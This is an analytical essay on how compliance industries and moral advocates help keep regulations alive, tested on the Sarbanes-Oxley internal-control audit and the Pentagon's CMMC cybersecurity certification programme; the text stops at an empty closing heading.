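# Compliance industries and bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions behind lasting regulation

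## Why a rule gains defenders: the theory and its terms

A compliance industry consists of the firms and professionals paid to help others meet a rule or to check that they have met it. Most sizable safety and security rules produce one. Auditors sign reports, consultants prepare clients for audits, manufacturers sell the equipment the rule requires, and regulated firms hire their own specialists. These people lose work if the rule ends. Established firms may lose something too, since a rule they have already paid to meet can keep out competitors who have not.

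Economists have suspected for decades that such groups help to keep rules alive. The best-known version of this idea, "bootleggers and Baptists", adds that they succeed when other people support the same rule on moral grounds. The suspicion is strongest when a threat assessment (an official or expert judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is) is lowered but the rule doesn't change. The question has come up over company audits and airport security, and now comes up over the screening of synthetic DNA orders and the auditing of AI developers. Answering it takes some theory, because the reasons a legislature passes a rule may differ from the reasons the rule is still in place thirty years later.

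### Sunday closing laws

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how he came to the idea by correcting a misunderstanding in his own work. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators enough economics to stop them writing wasteful rules, but many of them already knew the economics. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared that the economists would succeed in removing the rules.

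Yandle's explanation starts from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches, which regarded drinking as a sin, lobbied openly for these laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them too because they gained a day each week without legal competition. The two groups did not need to meet or reach an agreement, since the churches' campaign helped the bootleggers whether or not the churches realized it.

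In the wider theory, a bootlegger is anyone who supports a rule and gains financially from it, and a Baptist is anyone who supports it on moral or public-interest grounds. Calling someone a bootlegger in this sense does not imply that they broke the law.

Regulators had their own reasons to like the arrangement. Yandle came to think it more likely that they were trying to limit their mistakes, their enforcement costs, and conflict with legislators whose districts had something at stake. He had earlier assumed that they were trying, and failing, to keep down the costs of regulation to society. A flat Sunday ban helps regulators with all three concerns. It requires few decisions, anyone can see whether a bar is open, and it looks fair because it treats every bar alike. A Sunday tax on alcohol might cut drinking by as much and bring in revenue, but somebody would have to set the rate, collect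 the money and defend both.

Yandle later added a claim about what makes regulation last. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he wrote that "durable" social regulation comes about when both groups demand it, and that the Baptists also watch over enforcement, which the bootleggers could hardly do themselves. He stressed that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. A ban on drinking on Sundays, rather than selling alcohol, would have been no use to them. The main example was the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal celebrated alongside most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost the advantage of its low sulphur content.

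Smith and Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2014) made a stronger version of the claim, that a regulation needs the support of both groups to emerge and endure. The book also sorts the coalitions by how close the partners are. A firm may borrow moral language where no moral group exists; the two sides may pursue the same rule separately; the bootleggers may fund or otherwise help the Baptists; or a politician may bring them together. By 2021 Yandle was arguing that such coalitions make favours easier for politicians to grant. A politician who does an industry a favour has to justify it to the public and then make sure the benefit arrives. Baptists supply the justification and both groups help with delivery, so governments grant more favours.

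### What Yandle borrowed

Much of this was already in George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler, a Chicago economist, had studied electricity regulation with Claire Friedland and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. He explained its persistence by arguing that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call the result regulatory capture, the steering of a rule or a regulator towards an industry's interests and away from the public's. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) revisit Stigler's argument in the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*.

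An industry can do this even though consumers outnumber it. Sam Peltzman's essay in the collection traces the reasoning to Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group has a lot at stake and can see whether the others are contributing. In a large group, each member's stake is tiny and people benefit from a campaign whether or not they contribute, so most sensibly leave it to others. Often they don't find out what is at stake, because finding out takes more effort than it is worth to them. Yandle added a point that the 1999 article calls a footnote, which is that neither money nor moral argument alone can get a rule through a democratic legislature.

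A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety certificate costs every manufacturer $2,000 a year. A manufacturer that sells a million units pays a fifth of a cent per unit, while one that sells a thousand pays $2. Yandle gives the real example of Weyerhaeuser, an American timber company. Protection of the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres of the company's land, but it also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's profits for the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier.

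Stigler's theory only partly fits a compliance industry. Stigler wrote mostly about regulated firms seeking protection from competition, whereas an auditor is a third party that gains customers from the rule. These two kinds of bootlegger can disagree, because an established manufacturer wants a rule that costs it little and newcomers a lot, while an auditor wants every firm to pay, including the established manufacturer.

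### Keeping a rule is different from passing it

Peltzman, who did much to develop Stigler's theory, concedes that economists still cannot explain well why regulation begins or ends. Industries opposed the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, but became prominent in running the rules once they existed. Part of the reason is that people invest in learning to deal with a particular set of institutions, and that knowledge becomes worthless if the institutions are abolished. A firm can therefore oppose a new rule and defend it twenty years later, out of self-interest both times.

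Dudley (2018) also reports in *Bootleggers & Baptists* that companies said they wanted less regulation in general, but that they and their moral allies often resisted proposals to remove particular rules. Dudley saw this from inside several US administrations and during the first 18 months of Donald Trump's administration.

A scheme that protects a trade makes its first members better off, but Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, pointed out that the gain does not last because it becomes part of the price of entry. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, explains that the price of whatever asset one must own to earn the extra profits rises to include their present value. Later entrants pay that full price and earn only a normal return. Yet in a line that Moorhouse (1984) quotes in *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*, they "usually will be injured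 by cancellation of the original gift", that is, by the end of the scheme.

Taxi licences are the standard example of a rule that gains defenders. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs, because that would wipe out the savings of drivers who had bought their permits. Phasing the system out was no better, since nobody buys an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin partly avoided the problem by giving new licences to the established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Kay was too pessimistic about New York in one respect, because ride-hailing apps later destroyed much of the value of those permits even though the city never abolished them.

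Political scientists reach a similar conclusion through the idea of policy feedback. Paul Pierson argued in the 1990s that policies shape politics as well as result from it. A pension scheme, for example, creates a group of pensioners with a shared interest and a reason to organise, which did not exist when the legislature voted. Eric Patashnik applied the idea to reforms in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) and found that passing a reform does little to secure it. Reforms tend to last where they break up the old interests and lead people to make new investments that depend on the change. On this view, a rule's most important defenders are unlikely to be the people who first lobbied for it, and may have been students or in another line of work at the time.

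Organised defenders make a rule politically harder to repeal, but politicians sometimes repeal it anyway. In 1970–71 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate trucking and railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while railways and shippers, who stood to gain from it, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that nearly every member had some truckers and a union branch in the district, and the plan failed. In 1975 Ford, by then president, asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years the whole of the 1971 agenda was law. The lobby had been as strong as the theory says, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the collapse of the railways was costing Congress billions. Yandle's 1983 article says reform usually becomes possible after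 shocks of this kind, such as new technology, shifts of population, changes in the price of labour or fuel, and new information.

### An invented example

Suppose a rule costs 100,000 firms $2,000 a year each, and the money goes to 50 auditors, who take in $4 million a year each. The total is $200 million a year. Someone proposes repeal, and a $1 million campaign for or against it would move the chance of repeal by ten percentage points.

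Ten points are worth $20 million a year to the firms together, twenty times the cost of the campaign, but only $200 a year to each firm. A firm that paid for the campaign alone would spend $1 million to gain $200 a year, and a firm asked to contribute $10 would do better to let the other 99,999 pay. Ten points are worth $400,000 a year in revenue to an auditor, so three of the 50 auditors could fund the whole campaign and recover the cost within the first year.

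That overstates the auditors' motive because it counts revenue rather than profit. If the rule were repealed, their staff would find other work and they would stop paying office rent. Suppose $3.4 million of each auditor's $4 million covers ordinary costs, including a normal return for the owner, and the other $600,000 is extra profit that exists only because of the rule. Ten points are then worth $60,000 a year to each auditor, so 17 auditors would together gain enough in a year to cover the campaign. They still have a far stronger reason to lobby than the firms do. But their motive depends on how much they would lose after turning to their next-best work, which might be very little for a large accounting firm with plenty of other clients.

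The firms may also be in a stronger position than they seem. If most of them already belong to a trade association, most of the work of organising is done. Olson recognised that an association that attracts members with other services can lobby as a by-product. Some firms may even favour the rule because it burdens their smaller competitors more.

Suppose the law allows only 50 accredited auditors, and one retires and sells the accreditation to a new auditor, who gets $600,000 a year in extra profit. If investors want a 10% return and expect the rule to last forever, the accreditation is worth $600,000 ÷ 0.10, or $6 million. If they see a 5% chance each year that the rule will end, the price drops to about $600,000 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or $4 million. At either price, the buyer earns no more than a normal return for the risk, because the seller has already taken the gain. If the rule is repealed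 soon after the sale, the accreditation the buyer paid millions for becomes worthless.

An original auditor who received a place for free loses an asset worth as much as the newcomer's, but the newcomer never had the windfall and may have borrowed to buy the place. The economist Dwight Lee, writing in *Regulation* in 2015, thinks bootleggers fight harder to keep a rule than they fought to get it, because people commonly struggle more against a loss than for a gain.

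This result depends on the cap of 50 auditors. If anyone could qualify, new auditors would enter until the extra profit was gone, and each would lose only the cost of training and accreditation if the rule were repealed. Even with the cap, the firms could in principle buy the auditors out. At $6 million for each of the 50 places, this would cost $300 million, or $3,000 a firm, which each firm would recover after eighteen months without the rule. But the difficulty of organising, which kept the firms from lobbying, also keeps them from arranging a buyout.

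### What the evidence supports

The most direct test comes from Arkansas, where the bootleggers are liquor stores and the moral opponents of alcohol sales are mostly Baptists. Arkansas lets each county vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. Stores in a "wet" county sell to customers from the "dry" county next door, and they lose that trade if the neighbour legalises. In *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, Horpedahl used the reports that campaign committees must file by law to find out who paid for the opposition to legalisation. These reports are unusually good evidence because they record spending in defence of an existing rule.

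According to *Not So Unlikely Coalitions*, Horpedahl's summary for *Regulation*, a question on allowing alcohol sales in a dry Arkansas county reaches the ballot only if 38% of registered voters sign a petition. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a question that reaches the ballot almost always passes. Opponents have to stop it earlier by challenging signatures in court, which requires lawyers. In Sharp County in 2008, a church-backed committee raised about $18,000, and another committee, funded by liquor stores and distributors, raised $56,000. Together they spent nearly 95% of the money on legal fees, and the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. In 2012 the stores did not take part, for reasons Horpedahl could not discover. The churches raised about $11,000 and spent most of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and the county voted to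 allow alcohol sales.

Other counties show a similar pattern. Eight petitions failed in seven of them in 2014 and 2016, and almost all of those seven had an identifiable liquor-store group. Eleven counties have legalised since 2006, and a large liquor-store group opposed legalisation in only one of them. In that county, the stores put up $157,500 and the other side more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart.

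This is decent evidence that money from people with a stake in a rule can keep it in place, but it is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The stores chose their fights, and may have chosen the ones they expected to win. The evidence also compares churches that had the stores' money with churches that didn't, so it is much less useful for judging how the stores would have done without the churches. The churches' contribution is the part of the theory that distinguishes Yandle's account from Stigler's.

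Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organisations jointly signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by US federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not those of business-dominated coalitions. Similarly, Lorenz found that bills in Congress were more likely to get a committee's attention when diverse interests backed them, while the size of a coalition and its campaign donations made no difference. Both results are consistent with the idea that unlikely allies are persuasive. Neither study tests the claim about durability, which would require following rules over time to see whether those with a compliance industry outlast those without.

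J. F. Shogren published a formal model of the theory in 1990, "The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers". A model of this sort can show that the theory is internally consistent, but not how often events follow it.

### Three complaints about the theory

The most damaging criticism of the theory is that it explains too much. Nearly every rule makes money for somebody, so a determined reader can find a bootlegger behind it after the fact. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once one knows the theory, "They are everywhere." The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* illustrates the problem. It cites research in which states that repealed their Sunday alcohol laws saw little change in fatal road accidents, and treats Yandle's theory as exposing the bootleggers behind laws that look useless, though such laws could survive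 just as well through habit or piety.

Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the beneficiaries in advance and then looking for what they did, as Horpedahl did with the filings. Tested this way, the theory sometimes fails. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, points to laws against raising prices after a natural disaster. Shopkeepers gain little or nothing from these laws, and no organised moral group is needed to promote them; politicians pass them because voters are angry. Art Carden's review of the 2014 book for the Independent Institute describes a different kind of failure, in which publicans and Methodists in Victorian London both wanted the Salvation Army off the streets, for different reasons as in the theory, but lost. The theory may still explain some rules, but cases like these are hard to reconcile with the claim that a rule must have both groups behind it.

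Another complaint is that people use the theory as an insult, as if finding someone who profits from a rule were enough to discredit it. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, grants in the collection on Stigler that companies do seek rules to stop competitors from underselling them. But he adds that judging whether a rule does harm requires looking at its costs and benefits. That seems right. If the audits in the example above prevented $500 million of losses a year, the auditors would be lobbying for a good rule as well as for their own income. The financial interest helps explain the details of a rule. Someone who accepts that sulphur is harmful can still ask why power stations burning clean coal had to buy scrubbers.

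The last complaint comes from the Baptists, who resent being cast as dupes. The Arkansas evidence mostly supports them. A pastor in Jacksonville said openly that he had used whoever was willing to help, and that he and the liquor stores had been honest with each other. In Sharp County, the church group was unhappy when the court merged its lawsuit with the other committee's, and a member insisted that it had never been willing to take alcohol money. Carden notes that Smith and Yandle do not claim that the two sides work together. Zywicki (2002), in *Baptists?*, instead asks whether environmental groups are pursuing interests of their own.

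Bootleggers do sometimes give money to Baptists, however. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched the comments that companies and non-profit groups sent to US agencies between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' foundations. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after receiving the company's money. The study compared each company and non-profit pair with itself over time, so the result does not merely reflect long-standing ties or shared concerns. After a donation, the two sets of comments were also more alike in wording, and when a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment. The donations may buy opinions, or they may just help groups that already agree with the company to comment at a useful moment, and the data cannot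 fully separate the two explanations. In either case, an agency that does not know about the donation may treat the two comments as independent.

### Four tests

Researchers can determine whether a compliance industry has kept a particular rule in place by dividing the question into four tests and checking each against evidence.

| Test | Question | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Who earns from the rule, and how much? | An identifiable group would lose a large part of its income on repeal | The work is a sideline, or clients would buy it anyway |
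| Advocacy | Did they act to keep it? | Lobbying records, testimony, lawsuits or campaign money show them opposing repeal or weakening | They stayed silent, or backed repeal, when the rule was in question |
| Alliance | Did moral advocates act with them or in parallel? | Both defended the same provision in the same dispute, jointly or separately | No moral advocates took part, or they took the other side |
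| Effect | Did this change whether the rule lasted? | A serious attempt at repeal failed, and records or a comparable case tie the failure to the campaign | The rule lapsed in spite of them, or similar rules lasted with nobody defending them |

Sharp County in 2008 passes all four tests, though its dependence is only inferred, because the filings record what the liquor stores gave but not how much trade they stood to lose. Trucking passes the advocacy test throughout, and passes the effect test in 1971 but not by 1980. Lobbying to pass or widen a rule counts as advocacy here only if the rule's survival was also in doubt, because a group that wants a wider rule may not care about keeping the existing one, or may be so sure of keeping it that it never has to defend it.

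Effect is the hardest test to pass, because rules also last for other reasons. Officials may keep a rule because they fear being blamed if they drop it and something goes wrong, or because nobody has made the effort to repeal it. The danger may also still be real, which would explain the rule's survival. Evidence of effect therefore has to include some sign that people able to judge the danger had come to think it was smaller, and that someone with the power to end the rule had tried to do so.

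## Auditors and the internal-control audit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2001 and 2002, accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, and their investors lost heavily. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires many companies listed on US stock exchanges to pay for an extra audit. Although the audit guards against fraud and error rather than security attacks, it is a useful first case because economists have spent twenty years measuring what the audits cost and achieve, and Congress and regulators have narrowed the rule several times.

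The extra audit covers internal controls, the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve each payment. Section 404(a) of the act requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give an opinion, called an attestation, on them as well. To do so, the auditor must test whether the controls are well designed and work in practice. In an audit of the accounts alone, the auditor can leave some controls untested and check the figures directly instead.

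The company pays the firm that already audits its accounts to do the attestation, and that firm has an obvious reason to keep its client happy. Consultants and in-house accountants also earn money from section 404, but mostly by helping managers make their own assessment under 404(a). The act gave auditors a new service to sell and also put them under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets auditing standards and inspects and disciplines audit firms.

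### What the audits cost

Auditors charge a single fee for auditing a company's accounts and its internal controls, so bills don't show the cost of 404(b) separately. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covers 98 companies that lost their exemption from the rule between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they became subject to it. Fees also rose by $80,000 the year before, when some companies pay for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent listed companies in general, but in 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, put the cost of attestation at a similar $210,000 per company per year.

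The first years were more expensive. Companies that answered a survey by SEC staff put the total cost of their first year at $759,000, including consultants and employees' time, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to narrow the rule. In 2007 the PCAOB dropped procedures it considered unnecessary, and SEC staff later found that costs had fallen.

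Small companies had the strongest complaint. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cited an earlier GAO report in which companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. The SEC had not yet made companies that small comply with section 404, which weakens the comparison as evidence against that section. It still shows that much of an audit's cost is fixed, so a rule that adds to the audit will burden the smallest companies most.

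### Whether they are worth it

Peter Iliev's 2010 study, which the SEC cites, compared companies whose public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) was just above or just below $75 million. Companies at or above that threshold had to comply with section 404 from 2004, but the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Iliev concluded that the costs of section 404 outweighed the benefits for small companies.

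However, companies below the threshold had been exempt from the managers' assessment as well as the audit, so the comparison measures all of section 404, not just the audit. Some companies also kept their public float low to stay exempt, which makes the two groups less alike than they seem. Dhammika Dharmapala found that companies clustered just under $75 million between 2003 and 2009 but hardly did so between 2010 and 2015, perhaps because the audit had become cheaper.

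Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) came closer to isolating the auditor's part. They compared audit fees at exempt companies with fees at companies worth less than $300 million that had to buy the attestation. The exempt companies saved an average of $73,165 a year. The researchers estimated that this saving was smaller than the harm from weak controls that exempt companies failed to disclose and so left unrepaired.

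A more recent working paper by Jennifer McCallen and colleagues found contrary evidence among companies that the SEC exempted in 2020. Most of them stopped buying attestations, yet their managers reported about as many serious weaknesses as managers at companies still under the rule, and the quality of their accounts did not measurably decline. This is better evidence about today's audits than anything from 2004, but auditors had tested these companies' controls until shortly before, and controls may take years to weaken.

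Attestation also misses many bad controls. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them, while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. Auditors gave the other 66% a favourable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public.

On this evidence, reasonable people can disagree about whether small companies should have to buy the audit. The dispute is now mainly about companies worth one or two billion dollars, for which there is much less evidence. The SEC expects auditors to find fewer problems at these companies, since larger companies tend to have better controls and more analysts watching them. It also concedes that the controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them.

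### How the rule shrank

The SEC repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies with a float below $75 million. In 2007 its chairman, Christopher Cox, told a House committee that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay, according to Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox*. The SEC granted more delays in 2008 and 2009 anyway. Congress then made the exemption from the audit permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The exemption covered about 60% of the companies that reported to the SEC at the time. The audit requirement had never taken effect for these companies, so auditors lost only fees they had expected to earn.

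Dodd-Frank also told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. Two large audit firms, Ernst & Young and Grant Thornton, sent comments, as did the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and the biotechnology industry's lobby. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the rule unchanged, having found that costs were falling and that auditors' tests were exposing weaknesses managers had not disclosed. Auditors kept the work as a result, but the staff's reasons were good ones regardless of the audit firms' comments.

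The next two changes favored business. In 2012 the JOBS Act exempted newly listed companies with revenues under $1 billion from the audit for up to five years, to encourage more companies to list. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenues under $100 million unless their float was very large. Small biotechnology companies had told the SEC that they would spend the savings on scientists and clinical trials, and one expected to save about $1 million in a year. The SEC granted the exemption even though its own data showed that low-revenue companies that had to buy the audit made fewer serious corrections to their accounts than exempt ones.

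Investor advocates have argued throughout that the audit protects confidence in company accounts and that no more companies should be exempted from it. Ho (2026), in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*, contrasts this with the view of the US Chamber of Commerce and the securities and biotechnology lobbies, which call 404(b) one of the most burdensome requirements on listed companies. Ho concludes that the business lobbies have persuaded the SEC to cut it back.

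The wording of the 2010 law helped them. It exempts any company that the SEC does not class as an "accelerated" or "large accelerated" filer. Those categories had existed mainly to set deadlines for annual reports. The SEC defines them, so it can shrink the audit requirement by changing the definitions, as it did in 2020, without asking Congress to repeal anything.

### The attempt to abolish the regulator

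At a June 2025 House subcommittee hearing on the act's costs, the chair, Ann Wagner, said that 404(b) could cost a small company more than $1 million a year (Ho 2025, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). That is several times GAO's median, though one biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 in audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs. Wagner called the attestation a "duplicative audit" (PYMNTS, *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*), while David Scott, a Democrat on the subcommittee, said that undermining the act would reduce investors' confidence.

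House Republicans had already gone further by passing a budget bill in May 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, decided that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate left it out.

Audit firms had mixed interests. The PCAOB's standards determine how much testing an attestation requires, and so how much an auditor can charge, but the board also inspects and punishes auditors. Representatives of the profession told GAO that the board's inspectors were raising minor issues about controls and demanding more documentation, which pushed up the cost of 404(b). The board's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. The auditors were complaining about how the board did its job, not asking for it to be abolished.

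The PCAOB has since become more lenient with the audit firms. The Trump administration gave it new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that the new board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. In November the SEC approved changes to the quality-control standard, which takes effect on 15 December, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. A lenient PCAOB may suit the firms better than direct supervision by the SEC, but the board survived in 2025 because of a procedural ruling, so we can infer little from its survival about anyone's lobbying.

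### The 2026 proposal

The largest threat to the auditors' business came in May 2026, when the SEC proposed to require the attestation only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion. Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for their first five years. Ho quotes an accountant who expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit if they listed. The SEC estimates that the change would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those now under the rule. Managers would still have to assess internal controls themselves under 404(a).

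The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the firms that audit listed companies, supported the aim of cutting unnecessary costs. But in its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), it opposed the five-year exemption and called the proposal too broad. In September it published a longer defence of the attestation and listed narrower reforms it could accept, such as clearer guidance and a more risk-based approach.

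The audit firm RSM US (2026) argued that companies would save little, because auditors would still have to test many controls to vouch for accounts that computer systems produce. If so, auditors would not lose much either. The firm accepted raising the size thresholds with inflation, but it warned that some auditors might stop offering attestation if too few companies had to buy it.

Investors' groups and unions objected more bluntly. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to the Regulators* (2026) presents a joint letter from 49 investors, unions and public-interest organisations urging the SEC not to grant the exemptions, and cites Enron and WorldCom. PRI, an international network of investors, argued that the attestation matters most for the mid-sized companies that the SEC wants to exempt. Congress let the SEC define its filing categories, but in a letter to the agency, the law professor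 George Georgiev (2026) doubted that this authorised it to excuse about four-fifths of listed companies from the audit and many other disclosures.

The SEC was still hearing from both sides in the autumn. Its *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) lists meetings with an international investors' network and a cancer-drug company in October, and with a group representing foreign companies on 9 November.

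### Applying the four tests

**Dependence.** Accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees under the 2026 proposal, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). The figure is plausible because it comes to about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies, a little above GAO's median for a group of smaller companies. The four biggest firms would probably bear most of the loss, since they collect the majority of audit fees, according to *Audit* (Hood, 2026).

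Few clients would keep buying the attestation by choice. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought it voluntarily in 2024. But going by GAO's 13% rise, the attestation makes up only about a ninth of what a client pays its auditor, and the auditor would keep the rest. There is also no capped number of licences that would lose their value, as there is in Tullock's transitional gains trap. The big firms therefore fail this test, though some smaller ones might pass it. The SEC thinks large firms with staff to spare could take clients from smaller rivals, so a smaller firm could lose whole audits as well as attestation fees.

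Auditors pass the advocacy test, at least for 2026, because they opposed a serious attempt to weaken the internal-control audit requirement. Fees may not be their only motive. The SEC has also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, which would cut auditors' interim reviews from three a year to one. The Center for Audit Quality responded only that auditors would provide assurance "under whatever framework regulators establish". A lobby that cared only about fees would probably have fought both changes, although reviews may be worth less to auditors than internal-control attestations.

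Large companies were not a second group of bootleggers here, although they might have welcomed a rule that weighed more heavily on smaller competitors. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) describes the audit as "long reviled by corporate managers".

The case clearly passes the alliance test. Auditors and investor advocates defended the same provision in the same proceeding, mostly in separate letters. Their aims only partly overlapped, since the advocates also wanted to keep disclosures about executives' pay and shareholders' votes on it. The auditors were more willing to compromise, much as Yandle would predict of a group that cares about a rule's details. The response from NASBA (2026), which represents the state boards that license accountants, fits the theory less well. NASBA urged caution about a broad exemption, but it also suggested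 alternatives that would pay auditors nothing, such as having a company's own audit committee certify its oversight of the managers' assessment.

**Effect.** The rule fails this test for small companies, because the exemptions grew in 2010, 2012 and 2020 even though auditors had money at stake and investor advocates on their side. The rule has hardly been tested for the largest companies, because nobody with the power to end it for them has tried. The 2026 proposal would leave it in place for roughly 1,150 companies.

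The size of the burden explains the difference better than the auditors' interests do, although auditors earn most from large clients and would defend that work hardest. When the SEC announced delays to section 404, very small companies that got a longer reprieve rose 1.3% in value compared with those that got a shorter one, according to research by Ivy Zhang that the SEC cites. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, Zhang found no significant difference. Small companies, and the biotechnology lobby in particular, had good reason to keep fighting the audit. Large companies disliked it but could afford it, and by 2010 they had already paid to set up their controls.

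There is also no agreement that the danger has passed. Companies made fewer corrections to their accounts in 2025 than in almost any other year of the past two decades, according to figures RSM US cites. RSM treats the decline as a sign that the audits work, but someone who wanted to repeal the rule could use the same figures to argue that companies no longer need it.

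## Assessors and consultants in the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme

The Pentagon's cybersecurity programme drew companies into a kind of checking that no rule yet required, whereas accounting firms were already auditing companies when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them an extra service to sell. In 2020 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Private assessors would check whether defence contractors protect the sensitive government data they hold. More than a hundred assessment companies had qualified by August 2026, but in July the Department had suspended the requirement to hire them, four months before it was due to take general effect.

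### What contractors must do, and who checks

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that since 2016 contractors have had to meet 15 security requirements to protect ordinary contract information, and 110 to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is more sensitive but still not classified. The 110 come from a standard by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. They include requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting what each employee can open, keeping logs and installing security updates. An assessor has to check 320 points to confirm that a contractor meets all 110.

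Before CMMC, contractors mostly attested to their own compliance. In 2019 the Department's inspector general, who had no stake in the result, found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Government assessors may find that a contractor's true score is 100 or 150 points below the one it reported, according to a director at Summit 7, a cybersecurity firm with an interest in saying so, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*. The maximum score is 110, but scores can fall far below zero.

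Self-assessment had remained unreliable even though contractors who lie about their security risk prosecution under the False Claims Act. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the assessors, said its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside checks that followed. To explain why, it pointed out that IT staff who report a failing to their bosses may be reporting their own poor work.

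CMMC kept the existing requirements and added checks, which depend on how sensitive the data is.

| Level | Data the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited assessor if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor, every three years |
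| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | The Department's own assessors, every three years |

The Department sets the rules, and the Cyber AB runs the system of private assessors under a contract for which the Department pays nothing. The Cyber AB authorises assessment companies after the Department's own assessors have checked that these companies meet the 110 requirements themselves. ISACA, a professional association, recently took over certifying individual assessors. Contractors choose and pay their assessment company, so the assessor depends on its client for business, much as a financial auditor does.

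Assessors may not advise the companies they assess, which creates work for consultants. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that IntelliGenesis, a small contractor, had already processed 50 documents for its certification and had paid a consultant to help with the technical questions.

This chain of organisations also slows changes to the standard. NIST issued a new version in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one. Officials at the accreditation body told GAO that they could need up to a year to update training and exams after the Department settled any new rules.

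### An industry ahead of its rule

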